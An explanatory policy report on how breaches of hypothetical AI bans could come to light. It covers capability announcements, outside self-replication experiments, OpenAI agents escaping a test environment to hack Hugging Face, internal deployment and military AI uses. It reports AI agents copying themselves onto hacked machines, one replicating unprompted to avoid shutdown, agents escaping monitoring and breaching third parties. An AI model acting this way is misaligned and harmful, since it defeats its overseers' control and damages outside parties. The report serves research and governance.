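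The concern about misuse is most convincing for dangerous details. In December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI said they had restricted access to findings about weaknesses in cryptography. A description of how a company protects its models could also help thieves. Yet eight of the 13 companies in the Index disclosed security measures in enough detail to earn the point. They included Anthropic and Google, which, Wan and colleagues note, had cited security as a reason for withholding other information.

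Charnock and colleagues propose that companies publish summaries and give sensitive details to regulators or auditors in confidence. This would answer much of the objection about competitors, and an authority can enforce a ban without the public seeing the evidence. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge, though, that companies would still fear that regulators will dislike what they find. A company that had broken a ban would have the most reason to fear this.

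### Which bans boasting could expose

The table compares what a capability announcement could reveal under five hypothetical bans.

| Prohibited act | What an announcement could reveal | What might stay hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Building a model that can find and exploit software flaws on its own | The capability itself, as with Mythos | How much help the model had in the tests |
| Training any new frontier model during a pause | That a new model exists | When its training began |
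| Using an unreleased model for AI research inside the company | Some of the use, if the company boasts of faster work | The tasks, the degree of human control and the start date |
| Training with more than a set number of FLOP | Very little | The total |
| Training on prohibited data | Very little | The sources |

A ban on a capability benefits most from companies' announcements, because the company would be advertising what the law forbids. The company could publicise only its model's other skills, but related skills can still reveal the banned one. Anthropic describes Mythos's hacking ability as a direct result of its general skill at understanding and modifying software. If another company announced similar scores for fixing bugs and said nothing about hacking, an authority would have good reason to test its model for hacking ability.

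If a pause on training had been in force, OpenAI would have come close to admitting a breach when it made its Navier–Stokes announcement, because it said the model was still in training. In other cases, a company could claim it had finished training before the pause started, and outsiders would have no published dates to check that claim against.

Publicity helps much less in enforcing a limit on training compute. It is hard to infer the size of a training run from a model's performance because developers keep finding ways to get the same performance with less computing power. Suppose the compute needed for a given test score falls by two-thirds every year. A score that takes 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP in one year then takes only 10²⁵ two years later. If the legal limit were 5 × 10²⁵, the first model would break it and the second would comply, even though their scores were identical. A company can also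 improve a model's results without adding to the training total by letting it work for longer or by running many copies together, as OpenAI did with its 10,000 agents.

All the announcements described here were lawful, so the companies faced no penalty for making them. A ban would add a penalty, and Anthropic's productivity figure for Mythos suggests that K, the value of a secret breach in the toy model, can be high. The rush to publish the Navier–Stokes proof shows how much OpenAI wanted the credit when there was no penalty for announcing it. It is weaker evidence of what a company would do if the same announcement could lead to the loss of its AI model.

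## Outside researchers who say AI models have crossed red lines

Outsiders with access to a model can test it for a forbidden capability without waiting for its developer to announce anything. Since December 2024, several teams have reported that AI models can copy themselves, and one declared that this crossed a red line. No law had set that line, but the claim led to an argument like the one an authority would face if a law did.

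### The proposed lines

In March 2024, leading AI scientists met in Beijing as part of a series called the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS). The resulting *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) proposed five red lines, on replication or self-improvement, power seeking, weapons, cyberattacks and deception. According to the newsletter *AI Safety in China #13*, 24 experts signed it, including the Turing Award winners Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao. Under the first red line, AI systems must not be able to copy or improve themselves "without explicit human approval and assistance".

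Someone who tells a model to copy itself and leaves it to work out how has approved the copying but not assisted it. If the rule requires both approval and assistance, the model has crossed the line, but if either is enough, it has not. The word "able" also makes the rule hard to apply, because it refers to what a system can do, whereas people approve particular acts. The signatories also did not specify where the copy must run or who may supply the computer. They asked for tests that would settle such matters before there was "a meaningful risk" of a crossing, and they wanted developers to bear the burden of proof.

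The second proposal came on 22 September 2025, when more than 200 public figures, including ten Nobel laureates, appealed to governments at the United Nations, as reported in The Star's *Scientists urge global AI 'red lines' as leaders gather at UN* (2025). Their *Global Call for AI Red Lines* asks for an international agreement on "clear and verifiable red lines" by the end of 2026. The organisers do not endorse any particular line, but one of their examples would prohibit systems "capable of replicating or significantly improving themselves without explicit human authorization". This wording avoids the puzzle about assistance but still does not define replication.

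### The Fudan experiments

Nine months after the Beijing meeting, four computer scientists at Fudan University in Shanghai announced that AI systems had crossed the red line on self-replication. *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line* (Pan, Dai and colleagues, 2024) reports tests of Meta's Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct. Both are *open-weight* models, so anyone can download their parameters, or weights. A language model only produces text, so the team connected each one to a *scaffold*, a program that turns the text into computer commands and returns the results.

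The researchers told each system to replicate itself on the local machine, then left it alone. Neither Llama nor Qwen ever refused. A trial succeeded if it ended with a second running copy that worked like the original and was separate from it. Llama succeeded in five trials out of ten and Qwen in nine. In three trials Llama did not identify what a working copy required, and in one failed attempt a system shut down its own model.

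Ten trials give only a rough success rate. The 95% confidence interval is about 24% to 76% for Llama and 60% to 98% for Qwen, so luck could explain the difference. But one genuine success is enough to show that a model can do something at all.

Pan, Dai and colleagues then tested 32 systems ten times each in a larger study, *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025). To succeed, a system had to get a copy of itself running in a separate container, a sealed-off software environment that behaves like another computer. This required logging in with credentials the team supplied and installing some missing software. Eleven systems succeeded at least once according to the abstract, but the discussion section gives nine. The best two succeeded in 70% of trials, and a model with about 14 billion parameters, small enough for a personal computer,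 succeeded in 30%.

In one extra scenario, which is relevant to the question of approval, the researchers told a Qwen system in a file that an upgrade would permanently shut it down, and asked it to keep the system and its processes running. It copied itself to another device, although nobody had told it to. Pan and colleagues give no success rate for this scenario. The instruction to keep the system running also comes close to suggesting that it copy itself.

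### Is copying enough?

Critics objected that the red line was not meant for this. On the forum LessWrong, a commenter on a post sharing the first paper's title, *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line*, described the task as copying a working installation "to another folder on the same computer with a bit of tinkering". Another pointed out that somebody could pack a language model into an ordinary computer virus and call the result self-replicating AI. That commenter thought the label meant little unless the AI spread better than a normal virus or did more harm.

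The first objection is a fair criticism of the 2024 trials that the team counted. The team also described an earlier run in which a system copied itself between two machines on a local network, but gave no success rate for it.

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, uses a more demanding standard called autonomous replication and adaptation. To meet it, an AI agent has to make money, use it to get computing power, install itself there and change strategy when something fails. Another LessWrong post, *Have frontier AI systems surpassed the self-replicating red line*, concludes that the Fudan systems did not meet that standard. The post calls the task "rather trivial" but accepts that the team had plausibly proved the capability.

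Pan and colleagues knew they had left out the acquisition of resources, which they treat as a separate ability. They argue that it will often be unnecessary, because users give AI agents access to other machines and agents may find passwords in files. In similar tests, OpenAI and Google had asked their systems to install small, unrelated models. Pan and colleagues argue that a full copy is more dangerous because it can copy itself again. In one of their demonstrations, a system told its replica to do so.

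These are good reasons to regard copying as a necessary step, but they do not show that it is sufficient. METR worries about replication because it could help AI agents avoid shutdown, and a system that can start a copy of itself but cannot obtain or keep a computer is still easy to switch off.

### Testing the parts separately

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests parts of the problem separately. Its RepliBench tasks cover obtaining a model's weights, obtaining computing power, installing a copy and keeping it running. They include passing financial services' identity checks and buying computing power from a cloud provider.

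According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time on 11 of the 20 tasks. By summer 2025, two models exceeded 60%. They did best at getting money and computing power, and worst at installing a copy and keeping access to the machine. The Fudan team had tested roughly the installation stage, so results there evidently depend heavily on how difficult the set-up is. AISI judged that models were unlikely to succeed in real conditions, where they would have to complete every stage in sequence without being detected.

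A model can do well on each part of a task and still usually fail at the whole task. If it had an independent 60% chance of passing each of four stages, it would pass all four only 13% of the time (0.6⁴). RepliBench scores therefore cannot establish that a model has crossed the line. They are more useful as a warning that a model is getting close, which is when the Beijing signatories wanted tests to be ready.

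### Models that break in first

In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, May 2026), the AI safety group Palisade Research instructed AI agents to break into another computer and set up a working copy there. Alibaba's open-weight Qwen3.6-27B succeeded in 16 of 48 attempts, or 33%. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in 81%, compared with 6% for a Claude model released nine months earlier. But the Claude models installed copies of a Qwen model, because they had no access to their own weights.

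These percentages leave out runs in which the model refused. Another Qwen model succeeded in nine runs, which is 19% of the 47 in which it cooperated but only 7% of all 124. The 7% figure describes the model as Alibaba released it, but 19% is the better measure of capability, since anyone can retrain an open-weight model to stop refusing.

In the longest demonstration, the researchers gave one prompt to a Qwen model on a machine in Canada. The model copied itself to a computer in the United States, that copy spread to Finland, and the Finnish copy spread to India. The three steps took 2 hours and 41 minutes, with no human help.

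The researchers had built the targets, though, and had given each a single easy flaw and no defences. They also told the agents which machine to attack and equipped that machine with suitable chips. The security expert Jamieson O'Reilly told The Guardian that such environments were "like soft jelly in many cases", as quoted in Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply*. Air and colleagues think that the main obstacle outside the laboratory is probably finding vulnerable machines with enough computing power.

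In the newsletter Import AI, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark describes a similar prototype from researchers in Toronto and Cambridge. Their agent found about 80% of the vulnerabilities, exploited about 53% of those, and copied itself after 88% of the successful exploits, using ready-made tools. Multiplying the three rates gives an overall success rate of about 37%.

Whether any of these experiments crossed a red line depends on which line one has in mind.

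| What the line forbids | Fudan, 2024 | Fudan, 2025 | Palisade, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Being able to make a working copy when told to | Crossed | Crossed | Crossed |
| Copying itself without an instruction to do so | Not crossed | One scenario, no success rate | Not tested |
| Copying itself onto a machine it has broken into | Not tested | Not tested | Crossed, against weak targets |
| Paying for its own computing power and surviving | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested |

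Other researchers would add rows to the table. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) requires the copy to run on other machines or clusters. *Self-Replicating Language Models* (2026) distinguishes copying a weights file from replication that can evolve, which requires offspring that differ from their parents.

The second row is the hardest to settle. AISI's 2025 report found no evidence yet of models trying to replicate spontaneously, according to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds*. But Air and colleagues cite a study by Zhang and colleagues in which more than half the models tested tried to replicate without being told to, when they controlled a cluster of machines and were under operational pressure designed by the researchers.

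As of December 2026, models can copy themselves when asked, and some can break into a poorly defended computer to do it. None of these teams has shown a model finding its own targets, covering its own costs and keeping its copies running. But the newest models Palisade tested date from spring 2026, and developers have released more capable ones since. The Global Call cites a 2024 forecast from a Google DeepMind evaluation, which gave 2027 as the median date for AI that can spread by itself on the internet.

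### What followed the claims

The Fudan papers drew wide press attention, including articles in The Independent, Forbes and the trade publication AIwire, which ran *AI Scientists From China Warn AI Has Surpassed the Self-Replicating Red Line* (2025). Palisade's study also drew wide coverage, including Euronews' *AI models can hack computers and self-replicate onto new machines* (2026). Experts interviewed for Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* were more worried about criminals using such agents than about AI escaping by itself.

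Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, who heads the French Center for AI Safety, responded to the Fudan result with "We just crossed a red line". Segerie later became a lead organiser of the Global Call, but it lists self-replication only as a possible red line. The Beijing signatories had proposed institutions to enforce their red lines, but their statement created none, so no official body could rule on the Fudan claim.

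Anthropic and OpenAI have both given autonomous replication less weight in their safety rules. According to Air and colleagues, Anthropic once treated it as a trigger for stronger safeguards. The company downgraded it to a "checkpoint" in 2024 and removed it from the thresholds for those safeguards in 2026. OpenAI moved replication to a research category that no longer holds up releases. Anthropic's first change came before the Fudan papers, so it was not a response to them. Neither company's changes necessarily reflect a view of outside tests.

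Governments have mostly discussed the issue rather than acted on it. The Global Call's organisers report six workshops in five countries and discussions with diplomats from more than 20, but no agreement on a red line.

### Why researchers publicise, and which models they test

The Fudan team stood to gain from a dramatic result. Its publicity page, *Breaking the Wall of AI Self-Replication*, presents the work both as a warning of existential risk and as the solution to a "long-standing open problem" that would inspire AI researchers. The page lists press coverage and endorsements, and calls Segerie's centre the "France AI Safety Institute", which makes a civil-society group sound like a government agency. It also credits a "novel capability elicitation technique", but the 2025 paper describes the scaffold as generic and not specially designed for dangerous capabilities.

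In the toy model's terms, these researchers had a high P and faced no sanction. A team that finds a model unable to copy itself gets fewer headlines, so the public probably hears too little about failures. Palisade, which warns of AI escaping human control, has an incentive of its own. These incentives don't make the results false, and both teams released enough of their set-ups for others to try them. The Toronto and Cambridge researchers redacted part of their manuscript, which makes their prototype harder to misuse but harder to check.

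Both teams relied on open-weight models because outsiders need accessible weights to show that a system can copy itself. Someone who rents access to Claude or GPT can test its skill at hacking and installation, as Palisade did, but any "copy" would still depend on the company's servers. Whether a closed model could steal its own weights depends on its developer's security, which outsiders can't examine.

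OpenAI and Google reported from their own tests that their models failed at much of the work. Pan and colleagues complain that the companies published too little about their scaffolds for anyone to explain the difference. An authority that relied on outside researchers would therefore hear mostly about companies that publish their weights, even if the most capable models belonged to companies that don't. Relying on outside researchers might also give developers another reason to keep their weights private.

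### What an outsider's claim would need

A usable red line would first have to specify who has crossed it. Meta and Alibaba trained the models, but the Fudan team supplied the scaffold and the instruction to replicate. Under a literal ban on developing systems capable of replication, the researchers could be in breach themselves, and their own paper would reveal it. The rule would need to exempt authorised safety tests, or it would discourage the people most likely to find violations.

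It would also have to fix the conditions of the test, including whether anyone tells the model to copy itself, which credentials and tools it receives, how well defended the target is, and how many attempts the model gets. Suppose a single success in ten attempts counts as a crossing, and a model's true success rate is 5%. The chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%, so two competent laboratories testing that model would reach opposite verdicts almost half the time.

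Once those details were settled, a second laboratory could repeat an outsider's test with the same scaffold before the authority treated the result as evidence of a breach. That laboratory could receive the scaffold in confidence, so that the instructions were not made public. If the law adopted the Beijing signatories' burden of proof, a first report could still immediately oblige the developer to show that its model had not crossed the line. For a closed model, the authority would also need the power to inspect the developer's security and to run the test inside the company.

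## The unreleased OpenAI model behind the Hugging Face breach

Outside researchers cannot test a model that its developer keeps to itself. The public learned of one such model in July 2026, after AI agents built on OpenAI models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for download. The agents had left their test environment during an internal OpenAI evaluation of hacking skills, and nobody at OpenAI had told them to attack Hugging Face. This was a breach of computer security, not of a ban on AI, but it left an unusually detailed record of who knew about an unannounced model's behaviour, and when.

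### Warning signs inside OpenAI

OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, published on 26 August, gives the fullest account of what staff knew. In late May, an internal team saw an agent use the internet when it should not have been able to. On 27 June, a monitoring tool flagged suspicious network activity, and responders traced it to a hacking test. The staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the test.

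On 4 July the agents' activity caused an outage in an internal software service. The next day, responders found that agents had gained administrator-level control of the service and took it offline. OpenAI privately told the software's vendor about the flaw on 6 July, and the tests resumed on 7 July. The leaders handling the outage did not realise that the agents had been communicating with one another, although the internal team had seen signs of this in May.

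Different groups of staff had each seen part of the problem before the attack on Hugging Face, which peaked between 11 and 13 July. OpenAI conceded that "some early signals" could have led it to respond sooner. It also estimated that the monitoring system it had installed by August would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face.

### How the public found out

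Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reported that an autonomous AI agent had got into part of the company's systems. The company said it did not know which model was behind the agent and had reported the intrusion to law enforcement. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer asking whether the intruder had reached OpenAI's data.

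On 19 July another alert went off at OpenAI, this time about unusual activity in its own network. While investigating, responders found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored, and they contacted Hugging Face on 20 July. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials because of the attack. It had also found the address of an OpenAI server during its own investigation.

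OpenAI (2026) publicly admitted on 21 July that its models were responsible. It named GPT-5.6 Sol, which customers could already use, and "an even more capable pre-release model". OpenAI also credited its security team with discovering the activity internally. The alert on 19 July was indeed internal, but the attack on Hugging Face had ended six days earlier. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face* cites a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI's confirmation came roughly ten days after the intrusion.

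On 28 July OpenAI clarified that the second model, described earlier as "pre-release", was an internal-only research prototype that it had never intended to release, and that no model planned for release was involved in the attack on Hugging Face. The August report added that only a few staff had used the prototype. It also disclosed that on 19 July a different unreleased model, from the same family as OpenAI's next public model, Astra, had gained administrator access inside OpenAI's own network. The July statement was accurate about Hugging Face, but readers could not have learned from it that a model related to an upcoming product had been involved in a separate incident.

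Hugging Face discovered the break-in independently, and OpenAI confessed that its model was responsible. Hugging Face might have identified the culprit itself, since it had the server address. OpenAI therefore had little to gain from silence by 21 July, when Hugging Face was already cooperating and law enforcement had been informed.

The admission still worked partly as a capability announcement. OpenAI called the incident "unprecedented" and said it involved "state-of-the-art cyber capabilities", but revealed almost nothing about the prototype or how it was made. Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?* quotes the security expert Marcus Hutchins, who called the statement "a PR announcement first and a mea culpa second". Hutchins may be right about the tone, but a wish for publicity does not explain the timing, because OpenAI had known of its models' role for about a day when it made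 the statement.

### What OpenAI disclosed and what critics wanted

The first demands for more information came within days. Forlini (2026), in *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details*, quotes Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member who now heads CSET. She wanted more visibility across the industry into "how AI companies are using their own AI internally", in addition to the tests they run before releasing products. John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who has since left, asked for a detailed transcript. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist of the AI safety group Redwood Research, posted a list of 13 things to investigate. ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack* reports that Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, called for "radical transparency" and asked OpenAI to release the details of the hack for others to study.

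By the end of July, Hugging Face had published a 23-page reconstruction of the attack, while OpenAI had added seven bullet points to its original statement. Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, noted that outsiders still did not know when OpenAI realised its models were responsible.

OpenAI answered that question in its August report, which did the company some harm. Without the report, outsiders would probably not know about the sighting in late May or the decision on 27 June to let the test continue. OpenAI's accompanying post, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), called the incident a "warning shot" and said the company had quarantined the prototype.

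OpenAI also let outsiders investigate. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes their six days on OpenAI's premises, for which OpenAI did not pay them. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work at METR, and Greenblatt was the critic who had posted the list. They found that about 700 agents had joined the attack and that roughly 95% of the agents involved ran on the prototype. OpenAI gave them more than a thousand unredacted transcripts and invited them back twice when their data proved incomplete. They called the exercise "an excellent precedent".

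The terms were restrictive, though:

- OpenAI set the period under investigation, 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the data came from 7 July or later.
- The investigators could not run the prototype. OpenAI told them that its own researchers couldn't either.
- OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report, and it removed some details of how it had trained and used the prototype.
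- The agreed questions excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the quality of its own investigation, and whether the misbehaviour was part of a wider pattern.

There was also far too much material for three people to read, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse it. Agents running on that model had joined the attack, and the three could not rule out that it had misled them.

Jackson and Ford (2026), in *The report into OpenAI's escaping models reveals a deeper problem*, object that the company responsible chose its investigators and decided what they saw. They also cite Cotra's view that the public should not have to rely on companies to invite investigators or share data voluntarily. The choice of Greenblatt suggests that OpenAI was not looking for a friendly verdict, but the limits on dates and questions are a stronger reason for concern. Wijk and colleagues did not see OpenAI's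 report before publication or check its claims, so OpenAI's account of what staff noticed in May and June has not been independently verified.

Some gaps remained after August. In *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, Forlini (2026) points out that OpenAI did not publish the exact prompt it had given the agents, and that its report contained less technical evidence than Hugging Face's. Wijk and colleagues did summarize the instructions, which told each agent to solve its task using only one specified method.

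### If no outside company had been affected

In July, The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* raised the possibility that OpenAI would not have identified the attack without Hugging Face's analysis. The August report makes that seem less likely. The alert on 19 July came from OpenAI's own network, and the stored credentials would have led its staff to Hugging Face. OpenAI would probably have found out on its own, but only after the attack was over.

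It is harder to say whether OpenAI would have told the public. Its response in early July, when the known damage was confined to the company, gives some indication. Agents had taken control of an internal service and caused an outage, and OpenAI told only the software's vendor, so nothing became public. This was not necessarily concealment. Companies rarely announce internal outages, they normally report software flaws in private, and the leaders in charge did not understand what they were looking at.

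In September, OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* reported that its models had affected other outside parties. By late that month the company had notified dozens of them, according to *OpenAI Says Misaligned Models Breached Third Parties, Notifies Dozens* (2026). In some cases models may have bypassed security controls, and in others they had posted unwanted material on websites. OpenAI also said some agents had sent training and evaluation data to outside services. It described the Hugging Face attack as the most severe case it had found. The public heard about the milder cases because OpenAI reviewed its models' past activity after that attack, so even a breach with an outside victim may not become public. Hugging Face had the tools to notice an intruder and was willing to publish before it knew who was responsible.

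If the agents had never left OpenAI's network, the company might still have written about them, since it has published accounts of how it monitors its internal coding agents. But it could have chosen the date, left out the missed warnings and described the model in general terms. Few people had used the prototype, and a company doesn't need to launch a model it never plans to sell, so the public might never have learned that it existed.

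### Why internal use attracts less notice

*Internal deployment* is the use of an AI model inside the company that made it, whether or not outsiders can also use it. The Hugging Face prototype is a borderline example, because the agents were being tested rather than doing the company's work. A model that writes the company's code or runs its experiments could go unnoticed even more easily, since its ordinary work would affect nobody outside the company.

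When a company releases a model, customers post its strange answers online, independent testers measure what it can do, and rivals study it for weaknesses. None of them needs the company's permission to speak. While a model stays inside the company, the only witnesses are employees, who have signed confidentiality agreements and may own shares.

To illustrate the difference with invented numbers, suppose each user of a public model has a one-in-100,000 chance of noticing and reporting a forbidden capability. With a million users, someone almost certainly will. Employees understand a model better, so suppose each of the 50 with access to an internal model has a one-in-100 chance. The chance that at least one of them reports it is then 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 39%. With ten employees, it is about 10%. The real chance could be lower, because employees face the same pressures and may all stay quiet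 for the same reason.

Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) argue in *AI Behind Closed Doors* that policymakers concentrate on the models companies release and overlook internal use. They expect companies to use their most advanced systems internally first, and never to release some of them. They found only limited evidence of how long companies already wait before releasing models. OpenAI had GPT-4 for six months before releasing it, and finished a voice-copying system in late 2022 but did not make it public until early 2024. The company Safe Superintelligence has said that its first product will be a superintelligent system, which implies that outsiders will see none of the models it builds before then.

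Stix and colleagues also suspect that companies take less care with internal models. A company tests the models it sells and adds safeguards to protect its reputation. It has less reason to do this for a model that no customer will see, and safeguards can make a model less useful to staff. The company may therefore discover a dangerous ability only when something goes wrong.

They called this part of their analysis speculative in 2025 because public evidence was lacking. The Hugging Face incident provides some. OpenAI had switched off certain safeguards to measure the models' full hacking ability, which is a sensible way to run such a test. But it admitted that it had monitored models' written reasoning mainly when staff used coding agents, and less closely in research experiments. One incident at one company doesn't show how common such gaps are.

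### Research that pays without an announcement

The discoverer of a mathematical proof gains nothing until other people see it. But a company with a model that speeds up AI research can use it to build a better next model, and later sell or announce that model without revealing how it was made.

Stix and colleagues give two reasons why a company might keep its best model to itself. First, AI researchers are among its scarcest and most expensive workers, and a model that could do their job would let a company with hundreds of them work as if it had millions. The income from selling access might look small by comparison. Second, releasing the model would let competitors use it to catch up.

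If a model makes a company's research 50% faster, the company does 18 months of work in a year and gains a six-month lead over rivals who started level with it. If the company announces the method after three months and the rivals copy it at once, the lead stops growing at six weeks.

In the toy model, this means that K, the value of a secret breach, can be as large as P, the value of a public one, or larger. Hiding is worth K − qS and revealing is worth P − S, so hiding is better by

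(K − P) + (1 − q)S.

If K is at least as large as P, this is positive for every sanction S above zero, unless discovery is certain. With P = 10, K = 12, q = 0.5 and S = 10, revealing yields 0 and hiding yields 7. An authority could not expect such a violator to come forward, so it would have to deter the violator with a sanction of at least K/q, here 24, or raise the chance of discovery.

Companies do have reasons to talk about internal research. Anthropic's boast about Mythos and staff productivity presumably appealed to investors and recruits. Developers also need money for chips, and so far the largest ones have kept selling powerful models while keeping some stronger ones for internal use. But investors can hear about research in private, as Preventive's backers did about embryo editing, and a company that had broken a ban would have good reason to tell them privately.

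### What developers could disclose

If internal use of AI models rarely becomes public on its own, an authority could ask companies to report it. Charnock and colleagues propose four categories of information to report, and concede that disclosing each carries risks.

| Category | Examples of what to disclose | Risks conceded |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | Scores on tests relevant to AI research, how far internal models differ from public ones, and the share of computing power they use | Rivals may learn of the company's strategy and speed up their own automated research |
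| Usage | The models' tasks, how long they work without human direction, and how many changes to training systems an expert reviews | Rivals may copy the company's methods, and regulators may object to weak supervision |
| Safety mitigations | Monitoring, other safeguards, and attempts to defeat them in tests | Attackers or misbehaving models may learn how to get around the safeguards |
| Governance | Who has access, which uses the company forbids, and how it handles alarming behaviour | Companies may avoid examining themselves closely, or excuse poor rules by pointing to worse ones elsewhere |

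For companies unwilling to report everything, they pick out four items: the behaviours a company watches for and how it would respond, how its internal models' abilities differ from its public models', its safeguards, and the share of changes to training systems that a human expert reviews. A company would report every 90 days, or sooner if its internal use changed significantly. They prefer this to reporting at each product launch, which would miss work unrelated to any product.

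The scheme from Charnock and colleagues might not have covered the prototype, because it applies to models that do sensitive work inside the company, such as research or maintaining its systems, and the prototype was mostly being tested. Charnock and colleagues regard reports of recent incidents as useful but do not include them among the four priorities. Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* that Europe's existing reporting rules may not have covered the prototype either.

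An honest report from OpenAI in early July could also have left out the warning signs, because the leaders dealing with the outage did not understand the significance of what the internal team had seen in May. The toy model assumes that violators know what they have done, but for a week after the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI did not know that it had anything to confess.

Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that outsiders would struggle to verify such reports. They think companies have little incentive to mislead, because a written record could embarrass them if the truth came out. That argument is more persuasive for a company that expects outsiders to look than for one hiding a forbidden project known to only a handful of employees. Outside inspection would help, and there is a precedent. In 2026 METR assessed the risks of internal deployment at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and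 all four let it use their strongest internal models.

Governments could also offer companies access to energy and help with security in return for information about their internal models, as Stix and colleagues suggest. A company would then benefit from informing the authorities even if the public never heard about the model. A company complying with the rules might well accept the offer, but accepting would risk exposing a company that was breaking them.

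OpenAI said on 18 November that it now monitors all internal use of models with access to tools, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026). This should make it harder for staff to miss another warning, but OpenAI still decides how much of what it finds to disclose.

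## Military and intelligence uses of AI

Soldiers and intelligence officers usually can't decide for themselves how much to publish about their work, as OpenAI could with its prototype, because governments classify that work by default and may prosecute anyone who discloses it. No treaty specifically bans AI in war, so neither Israel's targeting software nor the US military's use of Claude was a breach in the way He Jiankui's experiment was. But both became public, and how they did gives some idea of who might expose a breach if a ban existed.

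### Lavender

On 3 April 2024, the Israeli magazine +972 and its sister publication Local Call described Lavender, an AI system that the Israeli army had used to mark people in Gaza as possible targets. The reporter, Yuval Abraham, relied on six unnamed intelligence officers who had served in the war that followed Hamas's attack of 7 October 2023. Fortune (2024) reported that +972 shared their accounts with The Guardian.

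According to +972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’*, the officers said the army relied almost completely on Lavender in the first weeks of the war, and that it marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. One officer said the human reviewers were often only a "rubber stamp", in a passage excerpted by Longreads (2024). They spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to check that it was a man. The officers put the error rate at about 10%. If that held for the whole list, about 3,700 people on it had only a loose connection to a militant group, or none. The officers also said the army was willing to kill 15 or 20 civilians in a strike on one junior militant.

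The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) told The Guardian that it did not use AI to identify terrorists or to predict whether a person is one. It called Lavender "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence, and said analysts had to examine each target independently. On 7 April, an army spokesman publicly defended the use of Lavender to analyse information about alleged Hamas targets, according to UPI (2024). So the army confirmed that the tool existed, but disputed what it did and how far officers relied on it.

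The head of AI at Unit 8200, the Israeli army's electronic eavesdropping unit, had already described a very similar tool in a February 2023 presentation cited by Human Rights Watch (2024). The tool, "for finding new terrorists", dated from 2021. It receives data on people the army already suspects, looks for features they share, and scores everyone else by how closely they match. Officers then choose the score above which a person counts as a target. Nobody has confirmed which of the other people are civilians, so the army has no reliable list of innocent people against which to measure the tool's mistakes.

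Human Rights Watch believes this tool was either Lavender or another system built on the same technology. That makes the army's denial hard to accept, but it doesn't show how officers used the scores.

Unit 8200's commander, Yossi Sariel, apparently wanted an audience too. In 2021 Sariel published a book on AI-powered warfare, *The Human–Machine Team*, under a pseudonym, according to The Conversation. Human Rights Watch says the book describes a "target machine" much like Lavender, which might treat someone as more suspicious for repeatedly changing phones or for sharing a chat group with a suspected militant. The Guardian identified Sariel as the author in April 2024 through an email address in the electronic edition.

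The army also seems to have published some data by mistake. In May 2024, Human Rights Watch found that the source code of the army's evacuation website contained population figures and a running count of attacks for each of 620 blocks of Gaza. The data resembled press descriptions of a different system, which the army used to track whether civilians had left an area, so they provide little evidence about Lavender.

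Later reporting supported part of the officers' account. In December 2024 The New York Times, drawing on military records and interviews with more than 100 soldiers and officials, described an order from the first day of the war that let officers risk killing up to 20 civilians in a strike. The army acknowledged that its rules had changed but said they were lawful. The only evidence for the 20-second reviews is still the testimony of unnamed officers. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, points out that outsiders can't fully judge such claims without access to the army's systems.

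Insiders exposed the use of Lavender, while the officers who had publicised the technology described only how such a tool works. The insiders' account appeared almost six months after the war began, too late to affect the weeks it described.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

A company that supplies an army may learn of a forbidden use only from the press. In August 2025, The Guardian, +972 and Local Call reported that Unit 8200 was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft, which said it did not look at its customers' content, opened an inquiry after the story appeared. In September it found evidence supporting parts of the report and cut off some services to the unit.

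Anthropic had a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million, and its model Claude ran on classified networks. The company tried to settle in advance what the military could use Claude for. It wanted assurances that Claude would not be used for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human involvement. The Pentagon insisted on being free to use Claude for any lawful purpose.

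Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in February 2026 that current models were not reliable enough to run fully autonomous weapons. He also argued that the law had not caught up with AI's ability to combine scattered, individually harmless data, much of it for sale, into a detailed picture of anyone's life. The Pentagon answered that it had no interest in illegal surveillance or in weapons without human involvement, but that a private company should not have a veto over military operations. Both assurances are open to dispute. The Pentagon's own policy requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, which does not clearly rule out a fully autonomous weapon.

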